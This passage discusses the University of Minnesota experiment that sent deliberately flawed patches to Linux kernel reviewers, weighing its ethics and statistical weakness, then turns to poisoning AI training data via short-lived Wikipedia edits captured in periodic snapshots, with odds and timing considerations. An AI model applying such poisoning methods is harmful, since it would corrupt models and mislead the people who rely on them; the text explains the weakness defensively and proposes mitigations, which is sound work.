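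The experiment became public because the researchers discussed their paper on Twitter that November. Other academics complained to the conference the researchers had submitted it to. The row grew in April 2021, after people at the same university submitted poor patches. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel developer, suspected another experiment, asked colleagues to stop accepting the university's work and called for a review of all its past contributions. The people who sent the new patches turned out to have acted in good faith. A reader of LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021) counted 85 developers whom the official report thanked for helping with the review.

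The review found that none of the deliberately flawed code had reached the main version of Linux, according to TechRadar's *Linux review board says rogue researchers did not successfully insert buggy patches*. This is reassuring, but it is very weak evidence about the reviewers. If three flawed patches all fail, one can be 95% confident only that the true success rate of such patches is below about 63%. Ethical concerns aside, the experiment was too small to measure what it set out to study.

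The main ethical objection was that the reviewers had not agreed to take part. They lost time, and one had tried to mentor a newcomer who didn't exist. René Mayrhofer, one of the academics who complained, argued in the LWN discussion that wasted time is a harm, and that researchers who deceive people need independent oversight instead of deciding for themselves what is acceptable. The researchers explained in their apology that reviewers who knew about the test would have been looking out for the bad patches (Slashdot, *University of Minnesota Researchers Send Apology to Linux Kernel Mailing List*).

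Some LWN readers thought the critics were exaggerating. One compared the patches to the fake phishing emails that companies send to test their own staff, and objected to any comparison with medical experiments on unwilling patients. Another replied that a senior manager authorises those emails and that employees have usually agreed to monitoring. A better experiment would meet similar conditions. A project's leaders could approve the test, tell all volunteers that tests will happen at some point without giving dates, and make sure that no flawed item reaches a release. The warning might make reviewers a little more careful than usual, so the test would probably overstate how well they normally catch flaws, but having their consent is worth that small bias.

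The University of Minnesota accepted most of this criticism. It apologised for the extra work and called the project "inappropriately designed" in its *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021). The researchers withdrew the paper. The Linux report recommended an internal review process for patches and a guide to good practice for researchers who work with kernel developers.

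The episode also cast suspicion on people who had done nothing wrong. A handful of patches from two false accounts led to a review of several years of contributions, most of them from people who had nothing to do with the patches. Someone could disrupt a volunteer project by submitting a few bad items and letting others discover them, because the search for more might harm the project far more than the items themselves.

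### Brief edits that a snapshot preserves

The XZ attacker needed patience because the backdoor had to stay in place, but a false edit on Wikipedia can matter even if an editor removes it within minutes. AI developers often train on snapshots, which are periodic copies of the whole encyclopaedia. Carlini and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that a snapshot taken while a false edit is live still contains that edit after the article is corrected. They described this weakness but did not report an actual attack.

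If Wikipedia is copied once every two weeks, a false sentence added at a random time and removed an hour later has about a 1 in 336 chance of ending up in the next snapshot. Somebody who could predict when the copying would happen would have much better odds. The usual measure of Wikipedia's reliability, how quickly editors remove vandalism, therefore overstates how reliable the data is when it reaches a model.

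Developers can reduce the risk by checking each article's edit history and using only text that has survived for several days. A volunteer safety project gets the same protection against quick vandalism by delaying release.
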